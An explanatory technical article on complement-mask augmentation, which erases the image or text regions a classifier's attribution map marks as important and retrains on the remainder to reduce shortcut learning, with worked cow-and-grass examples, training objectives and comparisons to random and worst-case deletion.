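# Erasing the regions a model attends to: complement-mask augmentation as a regulariser against shortcuts

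## Shortcuts, attribution masks and the idea of erasing

Complement-mask augmentation trains a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input such as a photograph, so that its answers do not depend on a single cue. The method blanks out the part of each input that contributed most to the model's output, then trains the model to give the same label from the rest. The mask covers the blanked part, and the "complement" is everything outside it.

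In the usual example, most photographs of cows in a training set also show pasture, so a model can do well on them by detecting grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but its five top labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. A model can also report animals that are not there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

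Grass is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under conditions that matter. The shape of the cow is a core cue, meaning evidence that still predicts the label when conditions change. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. If the model is used only with a camera that watches one pasture, relying on grass may do no harm.

### One photograph from prediction to retraining

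An engineer has trained a convolutional network and gives it a photograph of a cow in a field, 224 pixels on a side. This kind of neural network slides small filters over an image and records where each pattern appears. The engineer trained it in the ordinary way, by adjusting its parameters to lower the average loss over the training examples. That average is the empirical risk, and minimising it with nothing added is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The loss on a single example measures how badly the output fits the label. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

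Suppose the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. The engineer now computes an attribution map, which scores how much each region of the input contributed to the output. One common method is Grad-CAM, which *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) builds into training. Grad-CAM starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds many small maps, one for each pattern. It takes the gradient of the "cow" score with respect to each map (how much the score would move if the map changed) and averages it over all positions to get one weight per map. It then computes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero. In a typical network the result is a 7 by 7 grid of scores, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

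Next comes the mask, M. Marking the top fifth of the 49 scores picks out ten cells; say that seven lie on the grass and three on the cow's legs. M equals 1 on those cells and 0 elsewhere, and the engineer enlarges it to the size of the photograph. (Some papers use the opposite sign and write 1 for what they keep.) The erased input is then

(1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ fill,

where x is the photograph, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the fill is whatever replaces the erased region, for instance zeros or the average colour of the dataset.

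The last step is ordinary training on the erased photograph, with the label still "cow". Suppose the probability p of "cow" has dropped to 0.40, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. The gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so it is 0.60 for the erased photograph, compared with 0.02 for the intact one. Training can reduce the loss only by using what is still visible, which may be the cow's head and back or a second shortcut, such as a fence. None of these steps distinguishes grass from cow, so if the ten cells had covered the animal's head, the same procedure would have erased a core cue.

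The ten marked cells are the attended region, and the word needs some care. "Attended" means "scored as important by the attribution map". Li and colleagues call their gradient-based maps "attention maps" although the network underneath is a plain convolutional one with no attention mechanism. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does have one: it computes attention weights, which set how much each position draws on every other position within a layer. A patch can receive a large weight in one layer and still make little difference to the final label, so the two need not coincide. (An attribution map can also be wrong about what the model used, which is a separate problem.)

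### Why ordinary training stops at the easiest cue

A network that relies on grass to identify cows may still have the capacity to recognise the cows themselves. Standard training tends to find simple solutions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pairs of small images joined one above the other. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, but the digit is much easier to recognise. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on the joined images. Swapping the vehicle halves at random barely changed the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits scattered the outputs as if the images no longer contained any information about the label.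 Yet one of the four architectures, when trained on the vehicles alone, classified 95.4% of them correctly.

In a companion experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data with one simple feature and many complicated ones, all perfectly predictive. The networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers removed it from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complicated features and again reached 100% accuracy. Complement-mask augmentation rests on the same premise, that networks will learn other cues once the easy one is removed. But the researchers knew which feature to remove and removed it everywhere, whereas complement-mask augmentation has to estimate the easy cue's location in each image from an attribution map.

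The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was noisy and could predict the label with only about 95% accuracy, while each complicated feature could predict it with 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and misclassified about 5% of test examples. Ensembles, which average several networks' predictions, and adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause mistakes, are common remedies, but neither removed this dependence.

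It is less certain how far this bias carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for such extreme bias came from semi-synthetic data, because researchers can define what a "feature" is in such data. Networks can also represent the features that this bias leads them to ignore. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way of finding networks that do use the vehicles in the digit-and-vehicle images.

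The worked example shows part of the mechanism. Once grass alone brings p to 0.98, the photograph contributes almost no gradient, so the network learns little more from it about the cow. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linearised model of a network with two coupled features of unequal strength. It also demonstrates the effect by training a small network on two classes of points in the plane. At first, only a curved boundary using both axes could separate the classes, and the network learned it. After the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network made almost no use of the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay,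 dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not change this.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between cues as a matter of cost. In their account training behaves like a search for the shortest description of the labels, with total length

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A grass detector has a small L and a larger D. A cow detector has a larger L and, if some cows in the data stand on sand, a smaller D. The cow detector wins once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If it costs 10,000 bits more to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per photograph, the switch comes at 100,000 photographs. If grass predicts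 the label in the training set as well as the cow does, the saving is zero and no quantity of similar photographs will bring the switch about. On a controlled set of coloured digits, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data much as this calculation predicts.

That account is also consistent with Shah and colleagues' noisy feature, because a dataset large enough for a network to learn a complicated cue in isolation may still be too small to make training prefer that cue. It also shows that the bias towards simplicity can be helpful. Marty and colleagues describe cues that are both complicated and unreliable, such as a large bank of watermarks specific to each source of images. In those cases, the bias keeps the network relying on the core cue until the dataset becomes very large.

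Simplicity may not fully describe what networks prefer. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn the average appearance of each class, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and only later finer statistics. It adds that networks might really prefer patterns that occur disproportionately often, which tend to be the simple ones in nature or in the data people collect. Either preference has similar implications for deciding whether to erase, since grass in cow photographs is both simple and frequent.

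### Why a good test score does not reveal the shortcut

The standard way to check a classifier is to measure its accuracy on data held out from training. This catches memorisation but not shortcuts, because the held-out photographs come from the same source and contain the same grass. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, a rule based on location and a rule that counts white pixels all pass a test drawn from the same images. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

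Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured a similar case. They added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit, with a shade that encoded the digit during training and was random in the test. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test, while the same network trained and tested on clean digits reached 98% and 96%. If the test squares had followed the training shades, the test would have missed the problem and made the network look better than the one trained on clean digits.

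With real photographs the gap is smaller and its causes are mixed. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten locations. It mislabelled 19.06% of pictures taken at those locations on other days, and 41.04% of pictures taken at nine new locations in the same region, with the same animals. Background can't explain the whole gap, because the error rate still more than doubled when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals, from 8.14% at the old locations to 19.56% at the new ones. Lighting and viewpoint also change from camera to camera, and erasing a patch of background doesn't correct for either.

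### From covering the object to surviving a lost cue

Researchers first erased parts of training images for reasons other than preventing shortcuts. Three methods from 2017 hide regions at random. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) overwrites one rectangle, covering between 2% and 40% of the picture, in about half of the training images. Its aim was to train networks that recognise partly hidden objects and overfit less. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut one network's error from 3.80% to 3.08%. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018, extended version) divides the image into a grid and hides each patch with a fixed probability, such as one half. Its main purpose was localisation, which means finding where an object is when the training labels only name it. A network trained on whole pictures of dogs tends to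 respond to the face alone, but if the face is sometimes hidden, it has to use the legs and tail as well.

The third method, Cutout, comes from DeVries and Taylor (2017), *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. They first built a targeted version that covered the regions where the network's internal activations were strongest. It worked well, but squares of a fixed size in random places worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting. Random erasing is therefore the natural control for any method that erases attended regions. But DeVries and Taylor measured accuracy on ordinary test images, where any shortcut in the training data would still have worked, so their comparison does not show whether targeting helps once a cue fails.

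Targeted erasing appeared that same year in image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, had only image-level labels such as "dog", and a classifier's heatmap covered little more than the head. They erased the top 20% of the heatmap from the image, filled the hole with the average pixel value of the training images, and retrained. The new classifier's heatmap covered the body. They repeated this until training no longer converged, then merged all the erased regions into one outline of the dog. *Find it if You Can* (2020) credits them with introducing adversarial erasing, and notes that later work moved the erasing inside training by blanking the network's internal feature maps instead of the image.

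Wei and colleagues' procedure works almost the same way as complement-mask augmentation, but its purpose is different. They used the classifier to produce the merged outline, so they needed every erased region to be part of the dog. If their procedure were run on cows that always stand in pasture, it could add the grass to the outline, which would be a failure. When the method is used against shortcuts, finding the grass is useful because the aim is to train a classifier that still predicts "cow" when the grass is gone.

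The difference in purpose can even reverse the training signal. Li and colleagues also erase the attended region and feed the result back in, but they train the network to give the erased picture a low score for the original class. If nothing recognisable is left outside the attention map, the map must cover the whole object. Complement-mask augmentation instead trains the network to give the erased picture a high score for that class. Li and colleagues also discuss shortcuts, using the example of boats, which nearly always appear with water, but they address them with human annotation of where the object is.

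Researchers have tried several ways to stop models relying on shortcuts. Ross and colleagues left the input intact and penalised each new model for being sensitive to the pixels its predecessor had used most. On toy images with two valid rules, the first model learned one rule and the second learned the other, without anyone specifying either. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closer to erasing in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. At each training step, they set to zero the internal features with the largest gradients for the correct label and trained on the rest, so that the network would generalise to kinds of images it had not been trained on. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) then erased attended regions of the input itself in *MaskTune*, explicitly to break a model's dependence on a spurious cue.

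## Writing the training objective

If the engineer retrained the cow classifier on erased photographs alone, it might get worse at intact ones, and intact photographs are what people will give it. The simplest remedy is to train on both kinds and add the losses. Write θ for the model's parameters, f_θ(x) for its output on an input x, and ℓ for the loss on one example. With n training examples, where xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ its label, the empirical risk is

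R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The erased-input risk is the same average over the erased inputs, which keep their original labels:

R_E(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ), with x̃ᵢ the erased version of xᵢ.

Training then minimises

J(θ) = R(θ) + λ R_E(θ),

where the erasure weight λ is a number, zero or larger, that the engineer chooses. Setting it to zero gives back ERM. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, minimise a sum of exactly this form.

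### The same objective as a penalty on reliance

The reliance gap, G = R_E − R, measures how much worse the model does once its attended regions are gone. Replacing R_E by R + G in the objective gives

J = R + λ(R + G) = (1 + λ)R + λG.

Suppose the average loss is 0.10 on intact photographs and 0.90 on erased ones, and λ = 0.5. The first form gives J = 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55. The second form uses the gap of 0.80 and gives the same value, 1.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55. Another model with the same loss of 0.10 on intact photographs but only 0.30 on erased ones has J = 0.25. The two models tie under ERM, but the second does better under the new objective because its loss rises less when the regions it attends to are erased. J can fall even if the fit to intact photographs gets slightly worse. At λ = 0.5, a change that adds 0.01 to the intact loss still lowers J if it reduces the erased loss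 by more than 0.02.

A small gap is not enough by itself. A model that ignores the photograph and gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on everything, so its gap is zero, but its J is 1.04. Both risks enter the first form with a positive weight, so a model cannot gain by doing badly on intact inputs. An engineer who wrote the penalty directly, as R + μG, could lose that protection. The expression equals (1 − μ)R + μR_E, which for μ above 1 rewards a high loss on intact inputs. Dividing J by 1 + λ shows which μ corresponds to a given λ:

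J / (1 + λ) = R + [λ / (1 + λ)] G.

The erased data's share of the total weight is λ/(1 + λ), which is a third at λ = 0.5, half at λ = 1 and four fifths at λ = 4. It would reach 1 only if the objective omitted the ordinary risk, as the method in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) does.

An image's influence on training depends on the size of its gradient as well as its weight. In the cow example, the gradient on the correct label's score had size 0.02 for the intact photograph and 0.60 for the erased one. With λ = 0.5, the erased photograph carries only a third of the weight but contributes 0.30, fifteen times as much as the intact one.

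*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses a similar gap to measure how much a finished model depends on one variable. It defines "model reliance" as the loss after scrambling the variable divided by the ordinary loss, and notes that the difference between the two would also work. The first model above would have a reliance of 9 by the ratio definition. The method scrambles a variable by swapping its values between pairs of examples, so every value still occurs in the data, whereas a grey rectangle in a photograph does not. A network may misclassify a photograph with a hole simply because its training data contained no holes, so the reliance gap for images reflects both the lost evidence and the unfamiliar fill. Some of the early fall in the gap may only be the network adapting to holes.

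### A mask that moves with the model

The mask comes from the model's own attribution map, so it depends on θ, and the erased data change as the model trains. The full derivative of R_E therefore includes both the direct effect of θ on the output, with the mask held fixed, and its indirect effect through the mask. The simple procedure keeps only the direct effect. It computes the mask, treats it as a constant, takes a gradient step, and then computes a new mask.

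With a hard mask of zeros and ones, treating the mask as a constant leaves nothing out of the gradient at almost every value of θ. The top ten of 49 cells remain the top ten under a small enough change in the parameters, so the derivative of the mask is zero. When the tenth and eleventh cells swap places, however, the mask jumps, the erased photograph changes, and the loss can jump too. The gradient doesn't account for this jump. Suppose a step reduces the loss on the photograph with its grass erased from 0.92 to 0.70. If the same step moves the attribution map towards the cow's head, the next mask covers the head, and the loss with that mask may be 1.20. The objective would then have risen even though the loss under the old mask fell.

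Each training step lowers a risk defined by the current masks, but the masks then change, and the risk changes with them. If a run settles, its final parameters are at best a local minimum for the masks they produce, which is a weaker property than minimising J. A run is not guaranteed to settle, since a model could shift from grass to cow and back as the masks cover first one and then the other. Keeping intact photographs in the objective works against this, because the model can go on using both cues there. A rising erased loss does not by itself indicate a fault. The erased losses of two models are averages over different data, so an engineer has to test both models on the same masks to compare them fairly.

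One way to make the risk fixed again is to take the masks from another model. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a method for text classifiers, first trains a separate model to identify influential words, then uses its choices while training the final classifier. But the masks mark words that influence the first model, and the final classifier may learn a different shortcut.

Another idea is to restore the missing part of the derivative by making the mask smooth. Li and colleagues did so in GAIN, the guided attention network of *Tell Me Where to Look*. They replaced the hard threshold with

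T(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω(A − σ))),

where A is the attribution score, σ the threshold and ω the steepness of the transition, so the gradient can flow through the mask into the map. That suits a method meant to produce a map of the whole object. In complement-mask augmentation it would open a loophole. The network could reduce its erased loss by shifting the map onto empty sky, where erasing costs nothing, and go on relying on the grass. If the engineer holds the mask constant, the gradient gives no direct reward for that, so the cheaper procedure is also the safer one.

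### Averaging over random deletions

Masks drawn at random do not depend on the model at all, so the average loss over them is a fixed risk. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, worked out what this average amounts to for simple models. Take a linear model with output w·x, the sum of each feature x_d times its weight w_d, and a squared loss. Set each feature to zero with probability q, independently of the others, and otherwise divide it by 1 − q, so that its average value stays the same. The variance of each feature is then [q/(1 − q)] x_d², and the average loss over all possible deletions is

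(w·x − y)² + [q/(1 − q)] Σ_d w_d² x_d².

The first part is the ordinary loss on the intact input. The second is an explicit penalty, which anyone can compute without drawing a single mask, and it is exactly the reliance gap for random deletion. (In the paper's printed solution for this case the factor is q(1 − q), which does not match its own table of variances.)

Suppose there are two features, grass and cow, both equal to 1, with a target of 1 and q = 0.5. A model with a weight of 1 on grass and 0 on cow fits perfectly and has a penalty of 1. A model with a weight of 0.5 on each fits equally well and has a penalty of 0.5, so random deletion favours spreading the weight. If the grass instead fills a hundred pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, a model can still rely on grass alone with a penalty of only 0.01, because deleting a random half of a hundred interchangeable pixels barely changes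 their rescaled sum. Independent deletion therefore does very little against a shortcut that covers much of the picture. Erasing one large rectangle removes neighbouring pixels together and comes closer to removing the cue.

For a two-class classifier with the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy), the average is again the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The penalty is never negative and does not depend on the label, but it has no exact formula. van der Maaten and colleagues approximate it by half the product of two variances, that of the score under deletion and that of the label under the model's predicted probabilities. The second variance is largest when the model gives both classes a probability of one half, and falls to about 8% of that value at a probability of 0.98. The penalty for depending on one feature is therefore small when the model's prediction is already confident, at least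 for small changes in the score, where the approximation is accurate. For deep networks there is generally no such formula, so the engineer has to sample masks, and each extra copy of the data adds computation.

### Preparing for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, objected that random deletion may be the wrong model of how features go missing, and trained for the most damaging case instead. Their classifier is linear, with labels y of +1 and −1. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), which reaches zero once the margin y w·x is at least 1. For each training example they take the largest loss that deleting any K features can cause, and they choose the weights that minimise

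½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over Mᵢ of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·((1 − Mᵢ) ⊙ xᵢ)),

where Mᵢ marks exactly K features for deletion, ‖w‖² is the usual penalty on large weights, and C sets the balance between the two parts. Minimising a maximum in this way is called a minimax problem. The limit K is essential, as Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, explains: with no limit on the deletions, the data would carry no information at all.

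For a linear model, the inner maximum is easy to find. Feature j contributes y w_j x_j to the margin, so the worst deletion removes the K largest contributions. Suppose grass contributes 2.0, the cow's head 0.2 and its legs 0.1, giving a margin of 2.3 and a loss of zero. Deleting the grass reduces the margin to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.7. If the contributions were instead 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the margin would still be 2.3, but the worst single deletion would only reduce it to 1.4, and the loss would remain zero.

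The weight w_j is also the gradient of the score with respect to feature j, so the product w_j x_j is gradient times input, one of the basic attribution scores. For a linear model, erasing the K features with the highest attribution for the correct label is therefore exactly worst-case deletion.

Finding the worst mask exactly also removes the difficulty with moving masks. Globerson and Roweis, with Choon Hui Teo and Alex Smola, show this in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient on the example with its worst features deleted and the mask held constant. Where the worst mask changes from one to another, both give the same loss, so the objective has a kink but no jump. The objective is convex, so any local minimum is global. If the mask is only approximately the worst, the loss can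 differ between masks at a switch, and the jumps return. The chapter adds that even with the exact worst mask, the objective is typically not convex for a non-linear classifier.

The 2006 experiments compare this method with a support vector machine, the same kind of linear classifier trained without deletions. In a synthetic problem with 20 features, one much stronger than the rest, the support vector machine made more errors as the strong feature was missing from more of the test data, while the minimax classifier's error stayed roughly constant. On handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit and up to 150 of 784 pixels deleted at random in the test, the minimax classifier again lost less accuracy. It also filtered spam better on both email collections tested, on one of them even with nothing deleted. These were small problems, and the tests only removed features. They did not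 cover misleading features, such as grass behind a camel.

The digit images also show a drawback of worst-case deletion. It removes whatever supports the label most, which in a digit is the core cue, so deleting the 50 worst pixels turned a five into something very like a three. The method is pessimistic partly because it allows a different deletion for each example. Globerson and Roweis considered a milder version that deletes the same K features from every example, which is closer to a shortcut that fails everywhere at once. This version is still convex, but they found no efficient way to solve it for the values of K they needed, often around ten.

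van der Maaten and colleagues criticise the minimax approach for preparing against a case that is very unlikely to occur. The criticism is fair for broken sensors, which fail without regard to what the classifier has learned. It has less force for shortcuts, because there the cue that fails may well be the one the model found most useful in training.

### Attribution as a shortcut to the worst case

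In a deep network, sorting the features no longer finds the worst mask. There are about 8.2 billion ways to choose ten of the 49 cells in the cow photograph, and the network would have to run on each to find the worst. A greedy search needs far fewer runs. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) uses one to train image classifiers that must withstand small malicious patterns. The search tries each mask in a set, keeps the one that causes the highest loss, and then looks for a second mask with the first in place. Ten such rounds over single cells would take 445 runs of the network per photograph, while Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass.

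Researchers have used gradients in the same way inside the network. *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) looks for the most damaging set of hidden units to switch off. According to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), the search starts from a random set and changes it in the direction the gradients indicate. The final set has to stay close to the random one, which prevents the search from cutting every connection through a layer.

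Complement-mask augmentation can therefore count as an approximation to worst-case deletion that takes little computation. The erased-input risk never exceeds the worst-case risk, because no mask does more damage than the worst mask of the same size, but it can be far lower. A low erased loss shows that the model performs well without the regions that the map marked, but does not show how it would perform without other regions.

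The approximation is poor when cues are redundant. Suppose there is grass on both sides of the cow, with strengths a and b, the cow's head has strength c, and the score for "cow" is min(1, a + b) + 0.1c. If all three strengths equal 1, the score is 1.1. Either patch of grass alone is enough to reach the cap, so the gradient for each patch is zero and the map marks only the head. Erasing two regions based on the map removes the head and one patch chosen at random, which lowers the score to 1.0. Erasing both patches would have lowered it to 0.1. Greedy search makes the same mistake, because removing the head is the only single deletion that lowers the score.

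A classifier with many classes creates a further mismatch between the Grad-CAM map and the loss. The map for "cow" marks regions that raise the cow score, but the loss also depends on the scores of the other classes. A region that mainly lowers the "horse" score may be very important for the loss and receive no attribution.

### What the right answer is after erasing

So far, the erased photograph has kept its original label. That is reasonable if the remaining evidence still determines the label or at least makes it likely. Van der Maaten and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they observe that deleting a few words rarely changes a document's topic. The assumption is riskier when the deleted words are the most informative ones.

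With plenty of data, a moderate violation does limited harm. If 70% of the photographs that look like a given erased one show cows, the cow probability that minimises average cross-entropy is 0.7, with a loss of 0.61. A well-fitted model would output that probability, and no amount of training would remove that part of the reliance gap. With little data, a flexible network may instead memorise the erased photographs or infer the label from the shape of the hole. The engineer computes the mask from the correct label's score, so the shape can differ between classes, and the network can learn to rely on shapes that will never appear in use. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a similar leak in text classifiers where one component selects words and another sees only the selection, so the first can encode the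 answer in the kind of word it picks.

*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) trains document classifiers to depend less on keywords, which it identifies as the words with the highest attention weights across the training set. Training on documents without their keywords and with the label unchanged worked worse than training the model to reconstruct the missing keywords from their context. For reconstruction, the context has to make the missing words predictable, but it need not determine the label.

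A second term in MASKER does aim for uncertainty, but it keeps the keywords, randomly drops much of the context, and trains the model towards equal probabilities for all classes. This assumes that a keyword alone should not determine the class, since "I ate an apple this morning" is not about Apple the company. Both terms therefore push the model to use the context, as complement-mask augmentation does. In a test of recognising reviews from unfamiliar product categories, the plain classifier scored 80.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The choice of words to erase mattered in this test, since reconstructing keywords raised the score to 83.3 but reconstructing randomly chosen words gave 80.5. Using both terms together gave 85.5.

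Another option is to drop the label from the erased term and train for agreement. Li, Tang and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy plus λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs on the full and masked texts. This divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average, and ranges from zero, when they are equal, to ln 2, about 0.69. In the cow example, if there were only two classes, the outputs of 0.98 and 0.40 would give a divergence of 0.23, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.92 for the erased photograph. Because the divergence is bounded, a badly chosen mask does less damage than it would under cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

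Agreement is justified when the erased words should not have affected the answer. It allows for ambiguous text, since the model only has to be equally unsure before and after erasing. But the model can also satisfy the agreement term by becoming less confident on the full text or by making the same mistake on both versions, and only the ordinary cross-entropy prevents this. Li, Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the most influential words may be genuine evidence, such as "excellent" in a film review. They therefore train another model on the influential words alone, and the more confident it is, the more likely they are to mask those words. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, *DBR* raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.6% on a test set where overlapping words are misleading, with no loss on ordinary data. Masking the words every time gave 67.4%. On a set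 of altered fact-checking examples, constant masking brought no gain (55.1% before and after), while selective masking reached 59.2%. Both versions used the divergence, so these results support selective masking but do not show whether agreement is a better target than the original label.

The last family of targets reverses the aim. GAIN, for example, trains the network to lower the correct class's score on the erased image. This is justified when the attended region should contain all the evidence for the class. Li and colleagues tested GAIN on 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. An ordinarily trained network got 42% of the first set and 30% of the second right, compared with 48% and 62% for a network trained with GAIN. The researchers think the GAIN-trained network had learned to treat boat and water together as the object, so it mistook water alone for a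 boat less often but still missed about half of the boats on land.

The original label should have roughly the opposite effect. It trains the network to predict "boat" when either cue is missing, which helps with the boat on land but may not improve predictions for the empty sea, or may make them worse. The choice of target therefore depends on which of the two errors matters. GAIN reached 84% on both sets only after the researchers added pixel-level outlines for 78 boats.

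Recent methods for explaining text classifiers also use the reversed target, but to train the mask. Brinner and Zarrieß penalise any probability above a small threshold that their model gives to the correct class after the selected words are removed. The penalty changes only the selection of words, and the classifier does not learn from the altered text. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) freeze the classifier and train a second network to produce masks, aiming to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the unselected part. They assume that text without its relevant parts should not allow any meaningful classification. In their own test, on DNA sequences from four superkingdoms of life, the classifier still placed 44.9% correctly from the unselected parts, where guessing would give 25%. Some evidence of the class therefore remained despite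 training meant to remove it, which weakens the explanation but gives some support to keeping the original label.

The two opposite targets can also work together if they apply to different networks. In *Find it if You Can*, a second network learns to identify the object after the marked area is erased. The first network is penalised whenever the second succeeds, so it learns to mark the object more completely. A further penalty on the size of the marked area keeps the first network from erasing the whole image.

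## Deciding whether erasing can help

Erasing can improve a classifier only if the classifier learns something from the erased inputs that it has not already learned and will need in use. Four small linear models, labelled A to D, show when this happens. In each, the label is +1 or −1, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the cues. A positive score predicts +1. The margin is the score times the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. Erasing a cue sets it to 0. At first, the mask covers the shortcut in every example, which is the best an attribution map could do.

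### When training has already weighed the evidence

In Model A, each cue is +1 or −1. The shortcut matches the label in 95% of training examples and the core cue in 85%, and their mistakes are independent. With the logistic loss and plenty of data, ERM weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 for the shortcut and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 for the core cue.

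Adding erased inputs to the training set does not change the best weights here. The erased examples contain only the core cue, which is still right 85% of the time, so its best weight is still 1.735. The shortcut is 0 in these examples, so its weight has no effect on them. The weights that minimise the empirical risk R therefore also minimise the erased-input risk R_E, and so they minimise R + λR_E for every λ.

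The classifier is still fragile because it follows the shortcut whenever the cues disagree. Its accuracy therefore equals the shortcut's, which is 95% in training and 50% if the shortcut becomes random. The average loss is 0.14 on intact examples and 0.42 on erased ones, and no choice of λ can reduce this reliance gap of 0.28. A large reliance gap is therefore not enough reason to expect erasing to help.

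This result depends on the mask always covering the shortcut. If the mask came from a map of the correct label's score, it would cover the core cue in the 5% of examples where the shortcut is wrong. Erasing that cue would leave only a misleading shortcut paired with the correct label, and training on these examples would lower the shortcut's weight. This would help because it singles out the exceptions, which an engineer could also do by giving them more weight in ordinary training.

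*Gradient Starvation* includes an experiment close to Model A. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, with random errors in a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. ERM scored 23.7% on the test. The paper's own remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, and it scored 68.4%. Its accuracy on the training data was only 70.0%, while colour alone would have given at least 80%, so the training data alone would have favoured colour. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test conditions, and they acknowledge that engineers generally cannot do this.

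Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, distinguish cases like Model A from what they call perception tasks, where the core cue completely determines the label. Hair colour in a portrait is one of their examples, and a clearly visible cow would be another. In a perception task, the best predictor on the training data doesn't need the shortcut. If ERM relies on it anyway, erasing could correct that.

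### When training has neglected a usable cue

Model B is a perception task. Both cues are always right, but the shortcut has size 1 and the core cue has size 0.1, as if the grass were vivid and the cow faint. Many pairs of weights classify this data perfectly, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the direction in which they grow is what matters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the direction of the weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

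For Model B, these weights are 0.990 on the shortcut and 0.099 on the core cue. If the shortcut flips, the score for a positive example is −0.990 + 0.010 = −0.98, so the classifier is wrong. If the shortcut is absent, the score is +0.01, so the classifier is barely right.

Suppose the erased examples must also have a margin of 1. The core cue has to supply all of it, so its weight must be 10. That also gives the intact examples a margin of 1, so the shortcut needs no weight. The new solution is (0, 10), and it scores +1 when the shortcut flips. Its norm is about ten times as large, which is why ERM did not produce it.

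Any λ above zero eventually leads to this same direction, because a constant factor on the loss matters less as the margins grow. But Soudry and colleagues also show that training approaches the final direction very slowly, so λ still matters in a training run of ordinary length.

The order of training matters too. Tuning the classifier on erased inputs alone after ordinary training, as *MaskTune* does, leaves the shortcut's weight at 0.990, because the shortcut is 0 in all of those inputs and its weight receives no gradient. If tuning stops once the core cue supplies a margin of 1, the score with a flipped shortcut is only 1 − 0.990 = +0.01.

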